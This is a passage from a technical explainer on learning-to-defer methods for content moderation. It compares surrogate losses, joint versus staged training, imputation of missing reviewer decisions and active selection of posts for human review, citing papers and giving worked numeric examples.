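The sum in the added term leaves out the deferral score, so the term depends only on the labels' scores relative to each other. Suppose the network outputs 0.05 for each of two labels and 0.90 for deferral. The classifier then gives the correct label a share of one half, and the added logarithm contributes 0.69. If the correct label's output rises to 0.09 and the wrong one's falls to 0.01, the contribution drops to 0.11. The classifier has improved, although the output for deferral is still 0.90.

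The added term removes the guarantee of realizable consistency. To compensate, Mozannar and colleagues tune both λ and a deferral threshold on validation data. When λ is small, the system behaves like a confidence cut-off, and the reviewer is least accurate on the posts they receive. As λ approaches 1, the system adapts more closely to the reviewer's strengths. The 2023 accuracy of 92.4 per cent on the tweets comes from this adjustable version, while the 2024 rerun used the loss without the added term.

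They choose λ for the highest team accuracy, which does not count the classifier's mistakes on deferred posts. A platform that may have to work without its reviewer should also measure the classifier's accuracy on all posts, and might accept slightly lower team accuracy to get a classifier that is more accurate on its own.

### Whether one loss can have both properties

In 2023, no loss was known to be both consistent over all functions and realizable-consistent. The cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses had only the first property, and the loss by Madras and colleagues had only the second. Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that their own loss was consistent, and they left open whether a loss with both properties exists.

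Mao, Mohri and Zhong answered that such losses exist. They defined a family that includes the realizable surrogate:

L = 1{m ≠ y} · Ψ(p_y) + 1{m = y} · Ψ(p_y + p⊥)

Here Ψ falls as the team's chance of being right rises. Choosing Ψ(t) = −log t gives the 2023 loss, apart from the factor of 2. Choosing Ψ(t) = 1 − t gives a linear loss, and there are versions between the two.

For the linear loss, it is easy to see why minimising it gives the optimal rule. Averaged over the possible labels and reviewer decisions for a text x, the loss is

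1 − [P(y = 1 | x) · p₁ + … + P(y = K | x) · p_K + q · p⊥]

where q is again the reviewer's chance of being right. The outputs sum to 1, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the largest of the label probabilities and q. The network then defers exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the best label. The linear loss is also realizable-consistent, by much the same scaling argument as before, so it settles the open problem.

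The 2024 paper also states that the logarithmic version is consistent, which would cover the 2023 loss, but a direct calculation contradicts this. Suppose a text is harmful with probability 0.55 and the reviewer always marks it harmful. The average loss is then

−0.55 · log(p_harmful + p⊥) − 0.45 · log p_acceptable

The loss is at its minimum whenever p_harmful and p⊥ add up to 0.55. Outputs of 0.275 for harmful, 0.275 for deferral and 0.45 for acceptable meet that condition, but the network then labels the post acceptable even though that is the less likely label.

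The logarithmic loss can also change when the network defers. For example, if a post has label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reviewer is right 72 per cent of the time whichever label is correct, the optimal rule defers. But the outputs that minimise the loss are 0.48 and 0.14 for the two labels and 0.38 for deferral, so the network classifies the post itself. It would defer only if the reviewer's accuracy were above 75 per cent. This causes only two extra errors per hundred such posts, and tuning the deferral threshold may remove some of them.

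Later papers have treated the 2024 result as settled. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, credit it with losses that have both properties. They prove that their own losses are consistent over all functions for a related problem, in which a system trains several classifiers and the router between them, with no fixed human expert.

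*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) extends the family to several experts. Its guarantee of realizable consistency requires Ψ to stay finite as the team's chance of being right goes to zero, which excludes the logarithm. The linear loss meets this condition and also has both properties with several experts.

The linear loss also has practical weaknesses. Montreuil and colleagues point out that it depends only on the total output given to acceptable answers and does not rank those answers. They also compare it to the mean absolute error, whose slope is very small when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose the outputs are 0.01 for the correct label, 0.98 for the wrong label and 0.01 for deferral, and the reviewer is right. The slope for the correct label's score is about −0.01 under the linear loss and −0.98 under the 2023 loss, so gradient descent corrects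 the mistake far more slowly under the linear loss.

The missing ranking may also lead to unnecessary reviews, because deferring is as good as answering whenever the classifier and the reviewer would both be right. Mao and colleagues tested the linear loss with two simulated experts on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The classifier kept only 27 per cent of the images, against 65 and 79 per cent with two older losses, and team accuracy improved by 0.3 points at most. The 2024 rerun on the Davidson tweets, with one reviewer, found no similar rise in deferrals. With the linear loss, the classifier kept 53.3 per cent of the tweets and team accuracy was 92.0 per cent, both close to the results for the 2023 loss. With an intermediate version, the classifier kept 57.9 per cent and team accuracy was 92.2 per cent, almost the same as with the one-vs-all loss, which has no guarantee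 of realizable consistency.

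## How the number of reviewer-labelled posts decides between joint and staged training

In most of the comparisons so far, every training post had both a reference label and the reviewer's decision. Platforms rarely have such complete data. A platform might have 100,000 posts with reference labels, produced by many annotators over several years, but only 1,000 that its current reviewer has judged.

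Public hate speech data also have many reference labels but far fewer labels from a typical annotator. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, so a majority vote can supply most of the reference labels. But only 106 annotators labelled 50 or more of the training posts, and 50 posts are about 0.25 per cent of the collection.

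Fifty decisions are enough to estimate roughly how often a reviewer is right. If the reviewer agreed with the reference label on 45 of them, the 95 per cent interval for their accuracy runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. But a rejector has to learn which kinds of post the reviewer handles badly, and five mistakes provide almost no information about that.

### What each method can learn from

Write n_l for the number of reviewer-labelled posts and n_u for the number of posts that have only a reference label.

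Plain joint training needs the text, the reference label and the reviewer's decision for every training post, because the system loss includes both the classifier's error and the reviewer's. This limits it to the n_l posts that the reviewer has labelled. Staged training fits the classifier without reviewer decisions, so it can use the other n_u posts for that step and needs the reviewer's decisions only to fit the rejector.

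With the platform's data above, staged training fits the classifier to 100,000 posts and the rejector to 1,000, while plain joint training fits both to 1,000. Ways around this limit include filling in the reviewer's missing decisions and choosing carefully which posts the reviewer labels.

### The two error bounds

In Proposition 1, Charusaie and colleagues give an upper limit on the system loss for each method. They assume that both groups of posts are random samples from the same source and that the model class contains the best possible classifier.

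The limits depend on the *Rademacher complexity* of a model class, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. To calculate it, we label each of n posts +1 or −1 by coin toss and find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels. The complexity is the average agreement over many repeats, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect fit. If a class fits random labels easily, a function chosen from it can fit accidental patterns in a small sample that don't hold for other posts. The complexity shrinks as n grows because longer sequences of random labels are harder to fit.

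Write Rad(H, n) for the complexity of the classifiers on n posts, Rad(R, n) for that of the rejectors, and w for the share of posts the reviewer gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system loss of staged training is at most

L(h*, r*) + Rad(H, n_u) + 2 · Rad(R, n_l) + 2 · min{w, Rad(R, w · n_l/2)} + C · √(log(1/δ) / min(n_l, n_u)) + w · exp(−w² · n_l/2)

and the system loss of joint training is at most

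L(h*, r*) + Rad(H, n_l) + 2 · Rad(R, n_l) + 2 · Rad(R, w · n_l/2) + C · √(log(1/δ) / n_l) + w · exp(−w · n_l/2)

The first term, L(h*, r*), is the lowest loss that any pair in the two classes can reach, and it is the same for both methods.

The second term is the error from learning the classifier on a finite sample. Staged training uses n_u posts to learn the classifier, while joint training uses n_l. When the reviewer has judged only a small part of the data, this is the important difference between the two methods.

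Both methods learn the rejector from n_l posts, so the third term is the same in both formulas. The fourth term arises because the rejector must also learn where the reviewer goes wrong, which it can learn only from the reviewer's mistakes. A reviewer with an error rate of 0.1 makes about 100 mistakes on 1,000 posts, and the proof conservatively assumes half that number. The staged formula caps the complexity in this term at w and the joint formula does not, but this difference comes from how Charusaie and colleagues wrote the proof, since the same argument would cap the joint term too.

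The fifth term, where C is a constant, allows for an unlucky sample. The last term covers the chance that the sample contains unusually few reviewer mistakes, and it is below 0.001 in both formulas for w = 0.1 and 1,000 decisions.

To see the size of the main difference, suppose Rad(H, n) is √(100/n). That gives 0.32 at 1,000 posts and 0.03 at 100,000, so the classifier term is ten times as large for joint training. To bring it down to 0.03, the reviewer would have to judge all 100,000 posts. (A class with a VC dimension of 50 has roughly this complexity if we ignore a logarithmic factor. The standard limit with that factor included is 0.63 at 1,000 posts and 0.09 at 100,000.)

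### Why the bounds do not settle the question

These formulas give upper limits on loss, so a smaller limit for staged training does not prove that its loss is lower than joint training's. The limits are also loose. With 1,000 reviewer-labelled posts, the classifier term alone contributes 0.32 to the joint limit, and the rejector terms can easily take the total past 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss on two labels. A platform can use the formulas to see whether more reviewer decisions favour joint or staged training, but not to calculate how many decisions it needs.

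A shortage of reviewer decisions also limits staged training. Charusaie and colleagues note that, for both methods, the number of reviewer-labelled posts needed to get within ε of the best loss grows like log(1/ε)/ε², so halving ε takes more than four times as many posts. If the rejectors were as complicated as the classifiers in the example, the third term would add 0.63 to both limits, while the extra reference labels would lower the limit for staged training by only 0.28. This reduction matters most when the rejector is much simpler than the classifier.

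The larger problem is the assumption that the model class contains the best possible classifier. This makes the capacity gap zero, and that gap was the main reason to train jointly. The proof uses the assumption to show that a staged classifier with little excess error across all posts also has little on the posts the rejector leaves to it. No classifier beats the best one on any post, so a large excess on those posts could not be offset by a negative excess on others.

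In the queue of 100 posts, the staged classifier makes 10 fewer errors overall than the joint classifier. But it makes 20 more on the general posts, which the joint team leaves to its classifier.

A rough calculation puts the capacity gap back. Suppose staged training would have a system loss g higher than joint training even with unlimited data, and treat the complexity terms as if they were actual errors. The rejector terms are the same for both methods and cancel, so joint training is better when

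√(100/n_l) < g + √(100/n_u)

With n_u = 100,000, the two methods draw level at these points:

| Capacity gap, g | Reviewer-labelled posts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| 1 percentage point | about 58,000 |
| 5 percentage points | about 15,000 |
| 9 percentage points, as in the queue | about 6,800 |

Real thresholds could be far from these, since the complexity terms are only upper bounds on the errors. But the number of reviews needed depends on the gap as well as on the amount of data. A platform with a crude classifier might gain from joint training after several thousand reviews, while one with a nearly ideal classifier might never collect enough.

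### Varying the share of reviewer-labelled examples

Charusaie and colleagues tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 training images with reference labels. They varied the share of images that also had a reviewer decision, and repeated the training 10 times for each share with a new random selection of images. The simulated reviewer was the one from their capacity test, who knows five of the ten classes and so is right 55 per cent of the time overall.

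Staged training used all 45,000 images to fit the classifier, and used the reviewer's decisions only to fit a second network that predicted the reviewer's errors. Joint training used only the reviewer-labelled images, with the cross-entropy surrogate and a tuned weight α.

Staged training was more accurate than joint training when the images without a reviewer decision outnumbered those with one. Charusaie and colleagues plotted the accuracies but did not state more exactly where the two methods cross. Labelling half of the 45,000 images would take 22,500 decisions. At an assumed 30 seconds per post, one moderator would need about 188 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

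The experiment agrees with Proposition 1 less closely than it appears to, because the staged classifier gets different data in each. In the proposition, it learns only from the posts the reviewer has not judged, so the main terms of the two limits are equal when n_l equals n_u. In the experiment, it learned from all the images at every setting, so it never had less data than the joint classifier. Any advantage for joint training when the reviewer has labelled a high share of the images must therefore come from something the proposition doesn't cover, such as limited capacity or the benefit of sharing one network.

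The experiment also used only the largest of the eight network sizes from the capacity test, the size at which joint training's advantage had been smallest. A much smaller classifier, which joint training helps most, might have moved the crossing point to a lower share.

Charusaie and colleagues also tried training the joint network on the reference labels alone before switching to the joint loss on the reviewer-labelled images. This did better than using the joint loss throughout, but still worse than staged training when reviewer decisions were scarce. But in an earlier test by Mozannar and Sontag, with reviewer decisions on 5,000 of 55,000 images, a joint network trained in two similar steps beat staged training by about one point. Their simulated reviewer was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in Charusaie and colleagues' test, so the advantage of staged training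 when reviewer decisions are scarce may not hold for every reviewer.

### A crossing point with numbers

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) gives more exact figures, although it studies a choice between several experts. It compares joint training with a rule that leaves a finished classifier unchanged and trains no rejector.

The rule uses *conformal prediction*, which gives each image a list of plausible labels, sized so that the lists contain the correct label with a chosen probability. If the list has one label, the classifier decides. If it has several, the image normally goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. On CIFAR-10 images, the rule needed 1,500 decisions from each expert, 800 to measure the experts' accuracy and 700 to choose the probability.

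Bary and colleagues then trained an established joint method on between 2,000 and 50,000 images, each with decisions from every expert, and fitted a curve to the difference in accuracy. They estimated how many decisions per expert the joint method needed to beat the rule reliably:

| Joint method | Decisions needed per expert | Share of the 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 17,196 to 25,879 | 34 to 52 per cent |
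| Started from a trained classifier | 11,407 to 17,678 | 23 to 35 per cent |

The range for training from scratch includes the halfway mark from the earlier experiment. The comparison is similar because the rule's classifier had learned from almost all the reference labels, while the joint method trained from scratch saw only the images with expert decisions. Starting the joint method from a trained classifier gives it some of that missing information, and it then needs fewer expert decisions.

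The joint method's eventual lead is small. With all 50,000 images and a ResNet-18 network, the joint method trained from scratch was 99.5 per cent accurate and the rule 99.2 per cent. The joint method also sent every test image to an expert, while the rule sent about half. A platform is unlikely to collect tens of thousands of extra reviewer decisions to gain 0.3 percentage points if that also doubles the reviewing work.

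With a single reviewer, there is no expert to choose, so this rule becomes a threshold on the classifier's uncertainty. It would miss variations in the reviewer's accuracy that a trained rejector can find, such as weakness on one dialect. Bary and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes an expert is equally good at all examples of a class, and they give dialect in hate speech detection as a case where learned deferral can do better.

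### Little data and few reviewer labels are different problems

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a large advantage for joint training with only 2,000 examples, using CIFAR-10 and the same kind of simulated reviewer. The joint system was 70.12 per cent accurate and the staged system 62.33 per cent, a difference of 7.8 percentage points.

Mozannar and Sontag reduced the whole training set, and every remaining image kept its reviewer decision. Their result therefore need not contradict that of Charusaie and colleagues, where reviewer decisions for only 2,000 of 45,000 images would fall well inside the range that favours staged training.

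| | 2020 test | 2022 test, where staged training won |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a reference label | 2,000 | 45,000 |
| Images with a reviewer decision | 2,000 | fewer than 22,500 |
| Images the staged classifier learned from | 2,000 | 45,000 |
| Images the joint classifier learned from | 2,000 | fewer than 22,500 |

In the 2020 test, staged training had no additional images to learn from, so it lacked its main advantage. The same would be true for a platform with only 2,000 labelled posts, all judged by its reviewer. If the platform also had 43,000 other posts with reference labels, staged training could use them to produce a much better classifier, even though the number of reviewer decisions would be the same.

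That explains why staged training lost its advantage, but not why it fell 7.8 points behind. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap to staged training needing two networks, one to label the images and one to predict the reviewer's accuracy, while their joint method trains only one. With 2,000 images, having to learn the classes twice hurts accuracy. In this test, the reviewer's accuracy depended only on the class, so whatever the joint network learned for labelling also helped it predict the reviewer's accuracy.

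If this is right, much of the gain came from sharing a network rather than from fitting the classifier to the reviewer's weaknesses. Mozannar and Sontag's settings support this explanation, because they used α = 1, which keeps every image's reference label in the loss. A later comparison by Montreuil and colleagues also supports it, since joint and staged training were almost equally accurate when the classifier and the deferral rule had separate networks. A platform could therefore start with an easier remedy, which is to build the staged rejector on the features its classifier has already learned.

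Joint training does not always win on a small dataset, even when the experts label every example. Bary and colleagues also tested 10,000 skin-lesion images with nine simulated experts. With ResNet-18, the joint method trained from scratch was 84.5 per cent accurate using 8,000 decisions from each expert, while the rule with the fixed classifier reached 89.6 per cent using 840. Starting the joint method from a trained classifier raised its accuracy to 89.2 per cent. That version also had twice as much training, so the version trained from scratch may have stopped too early.

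### What this means for text

Every training tweet in the Davidson tests had a reviewer decision, so the tests cover only one end of the range. Even with decisions on all of the roughly 15,000 to 17,000 training tweets, joint training gained little. The tests do not show how quickly it gets worse as reviewer decisions become scarce.

Using a pretrained language model probably weakens both effects seen in the image tests. The model has already learned from a lot of text, so a classifier built on it needs fewer reference labels, and a large n_u gives staged training less of an advantage. The classifier and the rejector can also both use the model's features, so they don't each have to learn the same things from a small dataset.

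Staged training can also have fewer usable reference labels than the total. Proposition 1 assumes that all the posts come from the same source under the same rules, but moderation policies change often, as Punzi and colleagues noted. Labels made under an old policy may teach the classifier the wrong rule. The platform should count only the reference labels and past reviewer decisions that still apply.

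### Choosing by data and capacity

The table combines the amount of data, the reviewer's share of it and the classifier's capacity. "Ample" capacity means the model class contains a classifier close to the best possible one.

| Posts with a reference label | Share the reviewer has judged | Classifier capacity | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand | All | Limited | Joint | Experiment: linear models on 1,000 simulated points |
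| A few thousand | All | Ample | Joint, with one shared network | Experiments, mixed: joint ahead on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, behind on skin lesions when trained from scratch |
| A few thousand | Less than half | Limited | Unclear | Reasoning only |
| A few thousand | Less than half | Ample | Staged, with a very simple rejector | Reasoning only |
| Tens of thousands | All | Limited | Joint | Experiment: small networks on CIFAR-10 |
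| Tens of thousands | All | Ample | Little difference | Experiments: Davidson tweets and Fashion-MNIST |
| Tens of thousands | Less than half | Limited | Depends on the capacity gap | Reasoning only |
| Tens of thousands | Less than half | Ample | Staged | Experiment: CIFAR-10 with a varying labelled share |

Most moderation platforms with a modern language model and one reviewer belong in the last row. The experiment behind that row used images and a simulated reviewer, so it is a reason to start with staged training but not to rule out joint training. When the reviewer has labelled between half and all of the posts, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either method. With only a few dozen reviewer decisions, the simplest deferral rule is a confidence cut-off based on one estimate of the reviewer's accuracy.

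For the rows that rest on reasoning alone, a platform can compare the two methods itself by training the joint system on a quarter, then half, then all of its reviewer-labelled posts. Each time, it would fit the staged rejector to the same posts but train the staged classifier on all the training data. If joint training does worse but the gap shrinks quickly as posts are added, it may be worth paying for more reviews.

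The comparison also uses reviewer decisions, because the platform needs test posts that neither system has trained on. The reviewer can skip test posts that both systems would classify without deferring, since only the classifiers' labels count there. Detecting a small difference still takes many test posts. If one system is right and the other wrong on 6 per cent of test posts, then with 1,000 test posts the measured difference in system loss has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is three times the largest difference between joint and staged training on the Davidson tweets in 2020. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 9,000 test posts.

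## Ways to train jointly with few reviewer decisions

Plain joint training has to leave out every post the reviewer has not judged. One way to include these posts is to predict how the reviewer would have done on them and train on the predictions.

### Filling in the missing decisions

Mozannar and Sontag tested this approach, known as *imputation*. It has four steps:

1. Compare each of the reviewer's decisions with the reference label and mark it right or wrong.
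2. Train a separate model to predict that mark from the post.
3. Use this model to fill in "right" or "wrong" for every post the reviewer has not judged.
4. Train the joint network on all the posts with the cross-entropy surrogate.

The surrogate depends only on whether the reviewer was right, so the error model doesn't have to predict which label the reviewer would choose. Predicting the label would be much harder, because with ten labels there are 90 ways to mistake one for another. A reviewer who is 95 per cent accurate makes only about 250 mistakes in 5,000 decisions, an average of fewer than three of each kind.

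The test used CIFAR-10H, which adds fifty crowdworkers' answers to each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the reviewer by drawing decisions from those answers. The simulated reviewer was 95.22 per cent accurate on average, with 91.0 per cent on cats and 97.8 per cent on horses. In each of ten trials, they used a random half of these 10,000 images as reviewer-labelled training data and the other half as test data. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had only reference labels. All values in the table are percentages.

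| Method | Team accuracy | Coverage | Classifier's accuracy on images it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, with decisions filled in | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.2 |
| Joint, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 |
| Staged | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 |

Joint training did better than staged training here, even though the reviewer had judged only one in eleven training images. Both joint versions learned from all 55,000 images, so the shortage of reviewer decisions did not limit them as it usually would. The staged team did slightly worse than the reviewer alone. Deferring every image would have matched the reviewer, so at least part of the staged method's problem was its routing.

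The joint team with imputation also sent far more images to the reviewer, about 483 per 1,000 compared with 205 for the staged team. It made 12 fewer errors per 1,000 images, which is about 23 extra reviews for each error avoided. If a review costs more than about 4 per cent of what an error costs, the staged team has the lower total cost at these settings. Mozannar and Sontag did not compare the methods at equal coverage.

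### Pretraining before learning to defer

The fine-tuned version in the table needs no model of the reviewer's errors. The network trains on the 50,000 images with reference labels, then uses the 5,000 with reviewer decisions to learn when to defer. Its accuracy was 0.26 points below that of imputation, a gap about as large as the variation between trials. Most of the gain over staged training may therefore have come from features that the two joint versions share, and little from the imputed decisions.

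In a similar test by Charusaie and colleagues, however, pretraining was not enough for joint training to beat staged training when reviewer decisions were scarce.

The reviewers' accuracy is a likelier cause of the difference than the share of images they labelled. Mozannar and Sontag's reviewer was highly accurate, so an unnecessary deferral did little harm. Charusaie and colleagues' reviewer guessed on half the classes and was right only one time in ten on those, so errors in the deferral rule did much more harm. The share of labelled images probably doesn't explain the difference, because it was 9 per cent in Mozannar and Sontag's test, low enough that staged training would be expected to win in the other study.

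The networks may have mattered too. Charusaie and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers, while Mozannar and Sontag's main CIFAR-10 experiments used a 28-layer network, which may gain more from pretraining. Neither study varied the reviewer and the network separately, so these explanations are guesses.

### Choosing which posts the reviewer labels

A platform can also get more information from each decision by choosing which posts to show the reviewer. Charusaie and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called *Disagreement on Disagreements*. It keeps a set of candidate rules for predicting when the reviewer will disagree with the reference label, and it sends the reviewer only posts for which those rules give different predictions.

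The test data has a single feature between 0 and 1, which could represent how closely a post resembles a new coded insult. Above 0.3, every post is harmful, but the reviewer doesn't know the insult and always marks the post acceptable. Below 0.3, half the posts are harmful, depending on the thread, and the reviewer opens the thread and always labels them correctly.

The algorithm isn't told about the 0.3. Its candidates all have the form "the reviewer is right below t and wrong above it", with a different t for each. In every round it sends the reviewer a few random posts from the range still in dispute, then discards the candidates that the answers contradict. With four posts a round, it might go like this:

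| Round | Range in dispute | Posts sent to the reviewer | Reviewer's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.12, 0.41, 0.66, 0.87 | right, wrong, wrong, wrong |
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.41 | 0.17, 0.24, 0.33, 0.38 | right, right, wrong, wrong |
| 3 | 0.24 to 0.33 | 0.26, 0.28, 0.31, 0.32 | right, right, wrong, wrong |

Twelve reviewer decisions have placed the threshold between 0.28 and 0.31. If the reviewer had instead judged twelve posts drawn at random from the whole range, the remaining gap would be about five times as wide on average.

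The algorithm then uses a surviving candidate to fill in "right" or "wrong" for a large set of posts with reference labels. Finally, it looks for a classifier and rejector that together make no errors on those posts. In this example, the classifier marks every post harmful and the rejector defers posts below about 0.3.

To bring the system loss down to ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of reviewer decisions needed is of order

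d(D) · Θ · log((Θ/δ) · log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε)

Here d(D) is the VC dimension of the candidate error rules, which is 1 for a single threshold. The *disagreement coefficient*, Θ, measures how large the disputed region is compared with the candidates' remaining error, and is 2 for a threshold. The number of reviewer decisions needed grows mainly with log(1/ε), whereas Charusaie and colleagues' guarantee for randomly chosen posts requires roughly 1/ε² decisions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε² by 10,000.

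That comparison overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the guarantee for randomly chosen posts also covers reviewers whose errors are partly unpredictable. If the errors are perfectly predictable, choosing posts at random needs only about 1/ε decisions, so the number would rise by a factor of 100 in the same case. The algorithm also reduces only the number of reviewer decisions, and the number of reference labels it needs still grows like 1/ε².

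The low count depends on two strong assumptions: that an error-free pair of classifier and rejector exists, and that one of the candidates predicts the reviewer's errors exactly. The second assumption fails if the reviewer judges 75 per cent of posts of some kind correctly.

One careless mistake by the reviewer can lead the algorithm to the wrong threshold. Suppose the reviewer had misjudged the post at 0.12 in round 1. The algorithm would have discarded every threshold above 0.12, including the correct one. In later rounds the reviewer would judge only posts below 0.12, so those decisions could never reveal the mistake. No error-free pair would fit the filled-in decisions, and a practical version that chose the best available pair would leave posts between 0.12 and 0.3 with the classifier, which would mislabel half of them, or 9 per cent of the queue.

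Charusaie and colleagues tested the algorithm on this one-dimensional data, averaging over 1,000 random training sets. It needed fewer reviewer decisions than staged or joint training to reach a similar error. The data met both assumptions exactly, so the test doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with an inconsistent moderator.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* presents a more tolerant method for choosing which expert decisions to request. It keeps every deferral rule whose estimated loss is within a set margin of the best, so one odd decision doesn't eliminate a good rule. The more the remaining rules differ on a post, the more likely the method is to request a decision. A decision requested with probability 0.4 counts 2.5 times in training, to make up for similar posts the method skipped.

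For T posts, the expected number of reviewer decisions grows roughly like √T if some rule achieves zero loss, and a refined analysis reduces this to log T. If no rule achieves zero loss, the bound gains a term proportional to T, so the guaranteed reduction in reviewer decisions is smaller when the reviewer is erratic.

In tests on ten standard datasets with simulated experts, the method matched the usual accuracy with fewer than 40 per cent of the expert decisions. Much of that saving came from asking at most one expert about each example. On the two-class datasets, which had two experts, the method used 35 to 40 per cent of the possible decisions, so it still needed an expert decision on 70 to 80 per cent of the examples. A platform with one reviewer should expect a saving closer to 20 or 30 per cent. The tests used staged training, although the paper extends the theory to joint training.

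### Learning from a dozen decisions

In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (2023), Hemmer, Thede and colleagues tried imputation with far fewer reviewer decisions. They first trained a network on all the reference labels and reused its features for the error model, which only had to learn how the reviewer's mistakes relate to those features.

The error model also learns from images the reviewer hasn't judged. In one version, if the model makes a confident prediction for a slightly altered copy of an image, that prediction becomes the training target for a heavily distorted copy. This assumes that the reviewer is consistently right or consistently wrong on similar images.

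The first test used CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes combined into 20 groups. The reviewers were simulated and knew 60 or 90 of the classes. With six reviewer decisions per group, or 120 in all, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method reached about 99 per cent of the accuracy it had with decisions on all 40,000 training images.

The second test used chest X-rays and a real radiologist's decisions. The task was to say whether an image showed airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. A panel of three radiologists supplied the reference labels. With twelve decisions from the reviewing radiologist, the joint method reached 99.1 per cent of the accuracy it had with the full set.

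A radiologist who is right 90 per cent of the time makes about one mistake in twelve decisions, so twelve decisions can reveal very little about where a good radiologist goes wrong. The error model may have succeeded mainly because it treated the radiologist as usually right, which would help much less with a moderator who has a serious weakness.

The missing 1 per cent also matters because it could be larger than the gain from joint training. If full data gave a team accuracy of 92 per cent, keeping 99 per cent of that would lose 0.9 percentage points. Joint training's largest lead over staged training on the Davidson tweets in 2020 was 0.49 points.

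With more decisions, a simpler model of the reviewer's mistakes is enough. With 40 decisions, Hemmer and colleagues' method predicted the weaker simulated reviewer's mistakes better than a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on the same features. The support vector machine was slightly ahead with 1,000 decisions and clearly ahead with 5,000.

The distortion step may not work well for moderation. A picture of a cat usually still shows a cat after heavy cropping, but rewording a post can turn a joke into a threat. Paraphrasing a tweet into standard English would also remove the dialect that might explain why the reviewer misread it.

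### Treating the missing decisions as uncertain

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) object in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* that imputation finalizes its guesses before joint training begins, so joint training can amplify the error model's mistakes. Their method keeps a probability for each decision the reviewer might have made and updates it during training.

It uses *expectation-maximisation*, a standard procedure for data with missing values that alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current model to estimate the probability of each missing decision and the probability that the reviewer should handle each post. The maximisation step uses those probabilities as weights to update the classifier, the deferral rule and a model of the reviewer.

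For example, take a post with the reference label "harmful". The current model gives the reviewer a 0.7 chance of marking it harmful, the classifier a 0.6 chance, and deferral a 0.5 chance. The method treats the reference label as if whoever handled the post had produced it. If the reviewer would say "harmful", the chance of getting that label is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the reviewer would say "acceptable", it is only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the reviewer would say "harmful" rises from 0.7 to

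(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.86

Nguyen and colleagues approximate this calculation, and their approximation also tends to move estimates of missing decisions towards the reference label. This could make a weak reviewer look better than they are, although the reviewer's actual decisions counteract this effect.

To compare methods, they plotted team accuracy against coverage and measured the area under the curve, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On CIFAR-100 images with two simulated reviewers, removing 70 per cent of the decisions had these effects:

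| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No decisions missing | 75.38 |
| Probabilistic method | 71.19 |
| Ignoring the missing decisions | 67.68 |
| Imputation in the style of Hemmer and colleagues | 66.52 |

Imputing the missing reviewer decisions worked less well here than ignoring the gaps, as it did with 30 or 50 per cent missing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the simulated reviewers' random mistakes, because of which similar images did not always get similar decisions.

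The paper's only test with a single reviewer used chest X-rays, with 20 per cent of the reviewer's decisions missing. The probabilistic method scored 93.40, against 91.79 for ignoring the missing decisions and 92.26 for the better version of imputation. The reviewer was 99 per cent accurate and most decisions were available, so this is weak evidence that the method would help a platform whose moderator has judged one post in a hundred.

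### How filled-in decisions can hide a weakness

The image and X-ray results don't show how well these methods work on text. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) includes a text task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative with a limited budget for human work. But it treats the human's labels as correct, so there are no reviewer errors to learn. In moderation, reviewer errors may vary with dialect, and filling in the reviewer's missing decisions could hide them.

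Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 100,000 posts are in a dialect the reviewer understands poorly. The reviewer is right on 75 per cent of these posts and 90 per cent of the others. The classifier is right on 85 per cent of the dialect posts, so it should classify them itself. The reviewer has judged 1,000 random posts, including about 50 in the dialect.

If the error model's features don't capture dialect, it will assign every post the reviewer's overall accuracy of 89 per cent. Only 50 of the dialect posts have real decisions and 4,950 have filled-in ones, so the reviewer appears to be about 89 per cent accurate on this group too. The rejector learns to defer these posts, and errors on them rise from 15 to 25 per hundred. More filled-in posts would not help, because they would be based on the same wrong accuracy estimate.

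Rounding can cause the same problem even if the error model is accurate. The error models of Mozannar and Sontag and of Hemmer and colleagues output only "right" or "wrong". "Right" is the more likely answer whether the reviewer's accuracy is 75 or 90 per cent, so an error model that always outputs the more likely answer would make the reviewer look almost perfect on every post.

A platform can avoid the rounding by using the predicted probability, q̂(x), directly in the surrogate for a post with no decision:

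L = −log p_y − q̂(x) · log p⊥

The original surrogate is linear in 1{m = y}, so if q̂(x) is accurate, this version has the same average as the loss with real decisions.

If the error model can't detect the dialect, the platform would need more real reviewer decisions on those posts. With 50 decisions, an observed accuracy of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points, too wide to show that the reviewer is worse than the classifier. With 200 decisions the margin is 6 points, which is narrow enough. The new decisions should cover a random sample of posts in the dialect, since posts that an existing rejector deferred may be unusually hard.

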